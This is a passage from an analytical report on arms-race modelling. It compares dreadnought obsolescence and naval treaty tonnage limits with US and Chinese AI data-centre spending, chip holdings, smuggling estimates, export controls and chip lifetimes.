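Historians disagree about how much value the older ships lost. According to 1914-1918-online, Dreadnought made all other battleships obsolete. People at the time had doubts, and in June 1909 the *Fortnightly Review* ran an article titled "Do Dreadnoughts only count?" Heavy guns fired slowly and often missed, so a ship with many lighter, faster guns might disable an enemy first. Ross reports that the article still favoured the 12-inch gun because its shells did much more damage. Much then depended on whether navies could learn to hit at long range, a problem the Royal Navy was still working on when it ordered Dreadnought.

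Germany's fleet is evidence that pre-dreadnoughts were not completely obsolete. In April 1914 the High Sea Fleet still had eight of them in full commission alongside its 13 dreadnoughts, which would make little sense if w were zero.

Some British ships had also lost their value before Dreadnought was finished. In July 1906 an MP complained that an official return listed as first-class five battleships that the Admiralty had recently called "three-quarters worn out" (Hansard, 1906). By August 1909 twelve of the British battleships in the 1904 return had left the effective list (Hansard, 1909), but Dreadnought was not to blame for all of these losses.

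The other dispute is about timing. Sandhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* gives the usual criticism, that the new type eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opening. Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history long dominated the subject, thought that other navies would have built such ships anyway and that Britain could build them faster and more cheaply. Some evidence supports him. An Italian designer had published the idea in 1903, and the United States began two similar ships in December 1906. But the United States did not complete them until early 1910, so Britain could have waited some time before anyone overtook it.

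John Brooks argued in 2007 that Britain should have waited. The Admiralty's traditional policy was to let others innovate and then outbuild them, and he thought that one more round of improved pre-dreadnoughts would have delayed the race without endangering Britain. Ross objects that Britain had already ordered the Invincible class, its first battlecruisers, and that slower battleships with fewer heavy guns made no sense beside them. This is a good reason for choosing the dreadnought design, but a weaker reason for building it so soon. Ross accepts that Britain was far enough ahead to have stopped building battleships for a while, but thinks that politics ruled it out. There was an outcry when the Admiralty dropped just one battleship from the 1906–7 programme.

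Other historians question whether battleships are the right thing to count. Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert, often called revisionists, argue in different ways that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy who pushed Dreadnought through, cared more about battlecruisers. In Lambert's account, Fisher wanted submarines and other torpedo craft to guard Britain's coasts. Fisher wrote in 1904 that torpedoes had made the traditional battleship useless. If he was right, a cheap weapon missing from both counts was devaluing dreadnoughts too. *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015) replies that the revisionists dismiss inconvenient documents as smokescreens, and that Fisher stationed a fleet of mainly the newest battleships facing the North Sea. Where he stationed the fleet seems better evidence of policy than a theory about missing papers, though it does not show that he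 was wrong about torpedoes.

Whether Britain gained also depends on the state variable. Britain never lost its lead in dreadnoughts, but it did badly on spending because it had already paid for a large lead in battleships and had to buy that lead again.

### Tonnage and a legal age

The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 chose to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) by total tonnage. A limit on the number of ships would have rewarded whoever built the largest ones. The treaty, published in Britain as HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

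Negotiators also had to define a ton. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), the United States objected to proposals that included part of a ship's fuel. Counting fuel would have penalised a navy that had to cross wide oceans. The treaty's "standard displacement" therefore covers a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Existing ships kept the tonnage their governments had given them, so the starting totals were not strictly comparable.

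Tonnage alone does not distinguish a modern ship from an old one, so the negotiators restricted quality. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, governments could rebuild old ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. A country could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and start building the successor after 17, but with listed exceptions, nobody could start one until November 1931. In effect, the treaty slowed obsolescence and set depreciation at about a twentieth of the fleet a year.

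The ships that left the fleet at the start were much younger than that. The 20 completed ships on the British scrapping list had an average age of just under 11 years. Dreadnought was 15, and Agincourt and Erin were only 7. Britain gave them up to reach an agreed total, so their ages don't show when a battleship became useless. But the remaining ships are also grouped in the tables by whether they came before or after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, which suggests that dreadnoughts had split into an old and a new generation.

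Later treaties changed the replacement timetable. In 1930 the signatories of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gave up the right to start replacements from 1931 to 1936, and the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 1936 set the age limit for capital ships at 26 years. For a fleet of 15 ships, the new age limit alone cuts replacement from one ship every 16 months to one every 21. The interval grew because governments agreed to keep battleships longer, not because the ships had become sturdier.

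The Washington treaty's replacement age of 20 years also applied to aircraft carriers, but the negotiators exempted the earliest ones by declaring every carrier in existence or under construction in November 1921 "experimental" and letting its owner replace it at any time within the tonnage limit. Weapons stockpiles were never purely cumulative, even when they consisted of expensive ships that could float for decades. Developers replace AI models much sooner than navies replaced battleships, but that is a difference of degree, and an arms race model has to include losses from the stockpile in either case.

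## Data centre spending by technology companies, 2023 to 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. It is the closest equivalent in AI to a military budget. Companies, rather than defence ministries, set most of these budgets, so a national total combines the decisions of firms that have their own customers and competitors.

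### How much the companies spend

The four largest American spenders have more than quadrupled their capex in three years (billions of dollars):

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast in October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

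The figures for 2024 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and those for 2025 from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, both by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald of Platformonomics. The company figures for 2023 are calculated from his growth rates for 2024, and rounding explains the small differences in the totals. The last column shows the companies' own forecasts, which Fitzgerald collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, added Oracle to the four and found that spending grew by 72 per cent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025.

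Chinese companies spend much less, though their budgets are also rising fast. Tencent's capex was CNY166 billion (about $25 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 (东方财富网, 2026, *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500%*). Alibaba spent CNY118 billion (about $18 billion) in the second and third quarters (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish such accounts, but unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 figure (cited in 丁, 2026, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*).

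If Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and Alibaba keeps up the same pace all year, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will together spend roughly $140 billion in 2026, about a fifth of the American total. This estimate is probably a little high, because ByteDance's figure is an upper limit. It also leaves out other Chinese companies and any state spending on chips and data centres, so it understates China's total.

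### From money to usable computing power

Some capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also buys trucks, warehouses and satellites, and only $96.5 billion of its $135 billion capex in 2025 went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Tencent's figure includes land, offices and intellectual property. Some AI spending is also not counted as capex. When Microsoft rents computing power from a smaller firm, the rent is an operating cost. Meta owns only a fifth of a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana and will pay to use it, which is also an operating cost. A company that switches from building to renting therefore seems to be slowing down even if its computing power grows just as fast.

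Technology companies' data centre spending pays for buildings and electrical equipment as well as computing hardware. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres. S&P Global (2026) estimates that a data centre has a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the four American companies' 2026 budgets would cover at most 24 to 30 gigawatts.

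Nvidia's chips also sell for far more than they cost to make. In November 2025 the company expected a gross margin of about 75 per cent, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, so production costs would take up about a quarter of its revenue. A country that could make identical chips at Nvidia's production cost would get about four for the price of one, before paying for their design. Comparing budgets would therefore greatly understate that country's computing power relative to a country that buys from Nvidia.

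Prices also change from year to year, and not always in the same direction. In 2025, the world installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the largest companies' capex grew by about 70 per cent. If those companies were typical buyers, a dollar bought about 60 per cent more computing power than the year before. In 2026, some of the extra money went on higher prices instead. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reported in April that sharply rising component costs had become the companies' main complaint. In May, ByteDance raised its capex plan for the year by at least 25 per cent, partly because memory had become more expensive, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

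Comparing American and Chinese spending raises the same currency problem as comparing dollars and roubles in the Cold War. Suppose a Chinese company spends the equivalent of $100 million at the market exchange rate, with $60 million going on imported chips and $40 million on land, construction and labour that cost half as much as in the United States. The local spending would cost $80 million in the United States, so the whole budget is worth $140 million. If the company buys Chinese chips instead, no exchange rate makes the budgets comparable, because Chinese chips differ from imported ones in performance as well as price.

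Export controls can also prevent companies from buying chips even when they have the money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on a call in November 2026 that supply restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they rent or build abroad. He said Tencent's next model might take longer as a result (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026).

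Even chips that a company can buy take time to install. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted about 2.1 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell processors in projects around the world on 1 July 2026. About 100,000 were running and 309,000 were being installed. The other 80 per cent had only been announced, and power, land and permits were among the constraints. Payment can come well before or after delivery. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus CNY69 billion, but would have been plus CNY17 billion without prepayments for computing power, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), which implies prepayments of about CNY86 billion. Amazon ended 2025 with more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had received but not yet paid for.

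### Who uses the chips

The companies that train the most capable models use a smaller share of the world's AI computing power than the spending suggests. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, which is 10 to 15 per cent of those in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent. Even with the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the five probably had less than half.

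Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but around half of that served its cloud business, and other products such as recommendation systems used part of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's frontier laboratory, had slightly under half of the company's total, including the computing power that runs its models for cloud customers. If that share still held in late 2026, less than a third of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking for DeepMind's work. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's computing power about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems for advertising and content.

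These estimates are tentative because neither Google nor Meta publishes the split. The remaining computing power still matters to a race, since it can be reallocated quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved this capacity from one frontier developer to another without new construction, so capex would not have shown it. A government might be able to redirect cloud capacity similarly in an emergency, although customers would then lose it.

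The frontier developers' share of computing power is also rising. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20 per cent of the total and maintain this difference in growth would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. A rising share would make total spending a better guide to frontier AI, but a model that assumes a constant ratio between the two would give wrong answers within a year or two.

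### Customers, competitors or the other country

In Richardson's equations, spending counts as part of an arms race only if it responds to the rival. American companies mostly attribute their data centre spending to demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Signed contracts support these statements. At the end of September 2025, AWS had a backlog of $200 billion in orders and Google Cloud had $155 billion, 82 per cent more than in 2024 (S&P Global, 2025).

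Executives speaking to shareholders have more reason to mention customers than China, so their silence about a foreign rival would be weak evidence against a race. The backlogs are stronger evidence of ordinary demand, but some of the customers are themselves racing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so demand that looks ordinary to a cloud company may come from competition between the two developers.

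The timing also suggests competition among American companies. An analyst at Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, dates the surge in spending to the launch of ChatGPT, an American product, at the end of 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45 per cent in 2023. AWS and Meta cut their capex that year, then increased it sharply in 2024. Google had an internal "Code Red" after ChatGPT's launch, but its data centre building did not accelerate noticeably for more than a year. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta needs to spend to secure its lead in AI, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". The firms appear to be reacting to each other, though they may also have responded separately to the same discovery about what the technology could do.

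There is better evidence that Chinese companies respond to the United States, but they are responding to American policy, not American spending. ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on domestic chips to reduce geopolitical risk and heed a call from Beijing. Tencent's managers expect the latest restrictions to speed up the development of a Chinese supply chain. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing power and total investment. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the plan at risk is for 20 gigawatts and may shrink until Alibaba's own chips ship.

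Richardson's term ky cannot represent a company that buys less because the rival country has made chips harder to get. A model would need a separate limit on what China can buy, and perhaps a second variable for China's capacity to make chips, since the same policy may increase that capacity.

It is hard to tell from the totals whether American companies respond to Chinese spending. Tencent's quarterly capex grew more than sixfold in the year to September 2026, but the increase was only about $10 billion, against the $210 billion that the four American companies spent in that quarter, so even a strong reaction to it would be hard to see. The new restrictions offer a better test because they are an external influence on Chinese purchases. If Chinese budgets fall in 2027 and American ones keep growing as planned, demand and domestic competition would explain American spending better than rivalry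 with China. The test is imperfect because chips that Chinese companies cannot buy become available to American ones, which could raise American spending for a reason unrelated to rivalry.

On present evidence, most American capex belongs in the constant g or in a negative a, which represents self-reinforcing growth, and little belongs in ky. This judgement applies to companies, but governments may still react to each other through export controls, subsidies and military programmes, which capex reflects only indirectly.

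### An early warning that does not add up to a stock

Spending is most useful as a sign of what a company intends. In January 2026 the four American companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by July they had raised their plans to $720–745 billion. A rival that watched only working data centres would have noticed the change much later. Purchase commitments show a company's intentions even earlier. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to future purchases worth $924 billion, more than four times its capex for the year, although this sum includes energy and other supplies as well as equipment.

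Spending plans can change. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its data centre construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors to expect slower growth. It reversed that guidance a quarter later, and its capex rose by 56 per cent in 2025. The warning that these plans give rivals is also one-sided, because China can read American companies' results every three months, while the United States has to rely on leaks about ByteDance.

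Total spending over several years does not measure the stock of equipment a company has now. The four American companies have spent over $2 trillion since 2001, but that sum includes servers they scrapped long ago and buildings that may last for decades. A dollar also buys more computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, AI chips have provided about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, and if the mix of purchases stays the same, 2026 accounts for 47 per cent of the four companies' spending since the start of 2023 but 58 per cent of the computing power it bought, before subtracting any losses.

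The difference between spending and computing power matters most when spending falls. Tencent expects its cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably decline. Lau said that in 2028 the company would use infrastructure it had already built, and that computing efficiency was doubling every year. A model with spending as its state variable would show Tencent scaling back in 2028, even though the company expects to have more usable computing power then than ever before.

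## AI chips held by the United States and China, and how long they last

Chips are the closest AI counterpart to a weapons inventory. They are harder to count than battleships because few companies publish what they own, and a chip in Malaysia may belong to an American company but be used by a Chinese one.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI estimates chip counts from sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. An H100 sold for about $28,000 in 2024, so each billion dollars of H100 revenue represents about 35,000 chips. The estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who later said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next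 one, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

Other sellers reveal less. Google designs its TPU chips with the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs from how much Google pays Broadcom and what one TPU costs. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. Its best estimate for 2025 is 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, but that may cover only chips that China made without foreign parts.

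Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, using company disclosures and analysts' reports of large purchases. It also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Most of the sales estimates have 90 per cent intervals whose upper end is about twice the lower end, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Comparisons between owners are somewhat more reliable than the totals, because an error in Nvidia's total sales shifts the estimates for all its customers in the same direction.

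### What an H100-equivalent counts

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

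This measures how much arithmetic a chip can do according to its specification, but a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. The measure leaves out memory capacity, how fast data moves from memory to the processor, how well chips communicate with each other, and software quality.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its arithmetic speed to comply with American rules but giving it fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. But running a finished model (inference) depends heavily on memory speed, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better at this than the H100. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, China's holdings would rise by almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies legally owned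 in total at the end of 2025.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and comparable memory speed, by Epoch AI's figures. If it sells for around $20,000, it offers less than a third of the arithmetic speed per dollar of Nvidia's B300, which is much newer than the H100, but about the same memory speed per dollar. But Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier, so in this respect the H100-equivalent probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips.

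Counting H100-equivalents can also misstate growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured with an index that includes memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A modeller who counts H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate growth in the number of agents a country can run, although the unit works better for training.

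### How much each country has

Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 leaves out some chipmakers, which probably account for less than a tenth of the world's computing power. The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

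The national shares depend on what "having" a chip means:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71%, five largest companies only | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Location, chips since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Access, including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | – | About 14% |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the location figures from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their 71 per cent and the 72 per cent in the second row measure different things, because the five have data centres abroad and other American companies also own chips.

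For China, ChinaTalk added up four sources of computing power:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, China's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gets nearly the same number by adding about 1.2 million legal and Chinese-made H100-equivalents to 660,000 smuggled ones. OpenAI alone used roughly as many at that time, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The chips inside China also had to serve Chinese shops, banks and search engines.

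ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand, using the computing power China would need to train and run its models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement gives only limited support to the total, because the demand estimate depends heavily on the share of China's chips assumed to be working at any moment. ChinaTalk assumes 20 per cent, within a range of 10 to 30 per cent, and notes that each percentage point moves the result by roughly 186,000. The estimate would be about 5.6 million at 10 per cent and about 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

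### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Chinese buyers could no longer import legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggled chips would provide most of the computing power inside China.

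Epoch AI combined two estimates of AI chip smuggling into China. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents missing or diverted from legal supply chains. Two cases account for nearly all of them. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Most of these allegations are still unproven. Epoch AI then estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling comes to light, which gives a median total of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each sells, and its median is 700,000.

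Because there are so few cases, a single indictment can change the estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Trade statistics provide separate evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

Chip holdings, like spending, are therefore harder to observe in China than in the United States, and an American government reacting to China's stock would be relying on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of two. Large data centres are easier to observe. Epoch AI tracks Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia by satellite, and infers when each building starts operating from signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents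 in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026. The largest American site has about fourteen times as much. Satellite images can show how much heat a building can shed, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing.

### Huawei's production

China's own chip production matters more as imports become harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. As with Rattinger's counts of Middle Eastern aircraft, a simple count hides most of the difference because one side's equipment is of a newer generation.

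Huawei's output also depends on a shrinking stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Advanced AI chips need this memory, which is made by stacking memory chips on top of each other, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, and the remaining half use a slower kind of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

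Some of Huawei's growth from 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026 comes from drawing down a reserve. A model that extrapolated this growth would not account for that.

### Chips rented abroad and the rule of November 2026

The largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's total is the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The biggest single uncertainty there is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ChinaTalk links to ByteDance and the American company Oracle. In such an arrangement, an American company can own chips that a Chinese company uses in Malaysia. A two-country model that takes American holdings from one table and Chinese access from another will count those chips twice.

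Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence for advanced chips even at its sites abroad, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But it could generally rent those chips from someone else without a licence.

The delay in sending data to distant chips seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using them for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it might. The chips that train a model must exchange data with each other very quickly, but they can all be in Malaysia while the engineers are in Beijing. The US government believes that training abroad happens. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026 of using restricted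 Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

On 19 November 2026 a new US rule extended the export controls on advanced chips to renting them. Four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, said the rule's purpose was to align remote access with the existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which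 is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

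If BIS enforced the rule fully and granted no licences, China could lose up to a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of what ChinaTalk thinks China can use. Splitting the work among small providers would hardly help, since replacing a million H100-equivalents in portions below the threshold would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

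Neither term in the stock equation covers this loss of access to rented chips. China's usable stock would drop within months, even though it had bought no fewer chips and none had failed. If American developers rented the same chips instead, the gap between the two countries would widen by twice the number that changed hands. The nearest equivalent in a naval race would be a fleet that one side leases from its rival.

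The rule is also better evidence of action and reaction than anything in the spending data. The US government is responding to China's computing power by trying to reduce it, rather than by adding to its own. It has also eased part of this policy. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

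### Four meanings of a chip's lifetime

Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to more than eight. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure four different things: how long a chip works before it breaks, how long its owner takes to depreciate it in the accounts, how long developers use that type of chip to train the most advanced models, and how long running it earns more than it costs.

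*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory caused 72. Together, those two causes account for 220 interruptions, a rate of about 1,490 a year, which equals 9 per cent of the number of chips.

However, an interruption does not necessarily mean that a chip has permanently failed. A reset may fix the fault, technicians may repair the part, and one bad chip can interrupt a run more than once. The 9 per cent figure is therefore better read as a rate of faults than as a rate of loss. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, a constant loss of 9 per cent a year would mean an average life of 11 years, and three quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

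The claim that AI chips last three years at most is doubtful. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts their useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect on how soon they physically fail. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the architect's statement to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote an interview from a service that pays industry insiders for their opinions. He offers better data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the graphics chips survived three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent were still working in the coolest positions and more than 60 per cent in the warmest. Newer chips use more power and may fail sooner, but nobody has published evidence that they fail as fast as Kshirsagar's source suggested.

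Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, called stretching such schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In Kshirsagar's example, if Microsoft spends $40 billion on computing hardware and writes it off over six years, the yearly cost is under $7 billion, compared with $13 billion over three years.

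Nvidia answered questions about chip lifetimes by pointing to the second-hand market, where older chips are bought for inference and scientific computing. Kshirsagar argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that this market is too small to absorb the chips that the largest companies will discard. From January 2025, Amazon moved partway towards the critics' shorter estimates by depreciating some of its servers over five years instead of six, citing the pace of development in AI.

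None of this changes how many chips are running, and a chip with a book value of zero computes as fast as before. Accounting life affects a race only through the companies' finances. If Burry is right, their profits will fall when they record the overdue write-offs, and they may then buy fewer chips.

**Time at the training frontier.** Epoch AI measured how long each type of chip stays in use for the largest training runs, counting from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. The median was 3.9 years for five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards (range 2.3 to 4.5) and 2.6 years for seven older designs.

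A buyer gets less time than this, because the period is measured from Nvidia's release of the design, not from the arrival of the buyer's chips. Someone who installs a chip 18 months after its release can expect a little over two years at the frontier. However, the figure may be too low, because Epoch AI left out every design that had trained a leading model in the previous seven months, possibly including those that stay in use longest.

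Falling behind the frontier is obsolescence rather than depreciation, and a count in H100-equivalents does not capture it. An H100 always counts as one H100-equivalent, while newer chips count for more, about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200. In the dreadnought example's terms, this sets w, the value of an old chip relative to a new one, at 0.4. Using this unit also means assuming that enough old chips can always replace a new one, which is truer of inference than of the largest training runs. Obsolescence also depends on the owner. American developers have moved on from the H100, but a Chinese developer whose alternative is an Ascend 950 at half the speed would still want an H100.

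Old chips stay in profitable use for a long time while demand is strong. Ma cites analysts at Alpine Macro, who say Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Goedecke quotes the head of AWS as saying in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2020.

The rental price of an H100 fell from over $8 an hour at its peak to $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar's conclusion that both prices had collapsed to little more than the cost of operation seems too pessimistic. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Staff, space and repairs add to this, but the gap between the electricity cost and the rental price is wide. The A100 also rented for 64 per cent of the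 H100's price despite having only a third of its arithmetic speed, which suggests that customers valued it for more than the speed that H100-equivalents measure.

Kshirsagar's argument is stronger where electricity is scarce. Goedecke gives the example of a newer chip that draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. A data centre with no spare power can replace two A100s with one such chip and do two and a half times as much work, so it will discard working A100s. A data centre with spare power will keep its A100s running alongside the newer chips.

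The δ in the stock equation depends more on when owners switch chips off than on when the chips break, so it partly reflects owners' decisions. Owners who can buy better chips retire their old ones sooner than they otherwise would.

### What wear does to a growing stock

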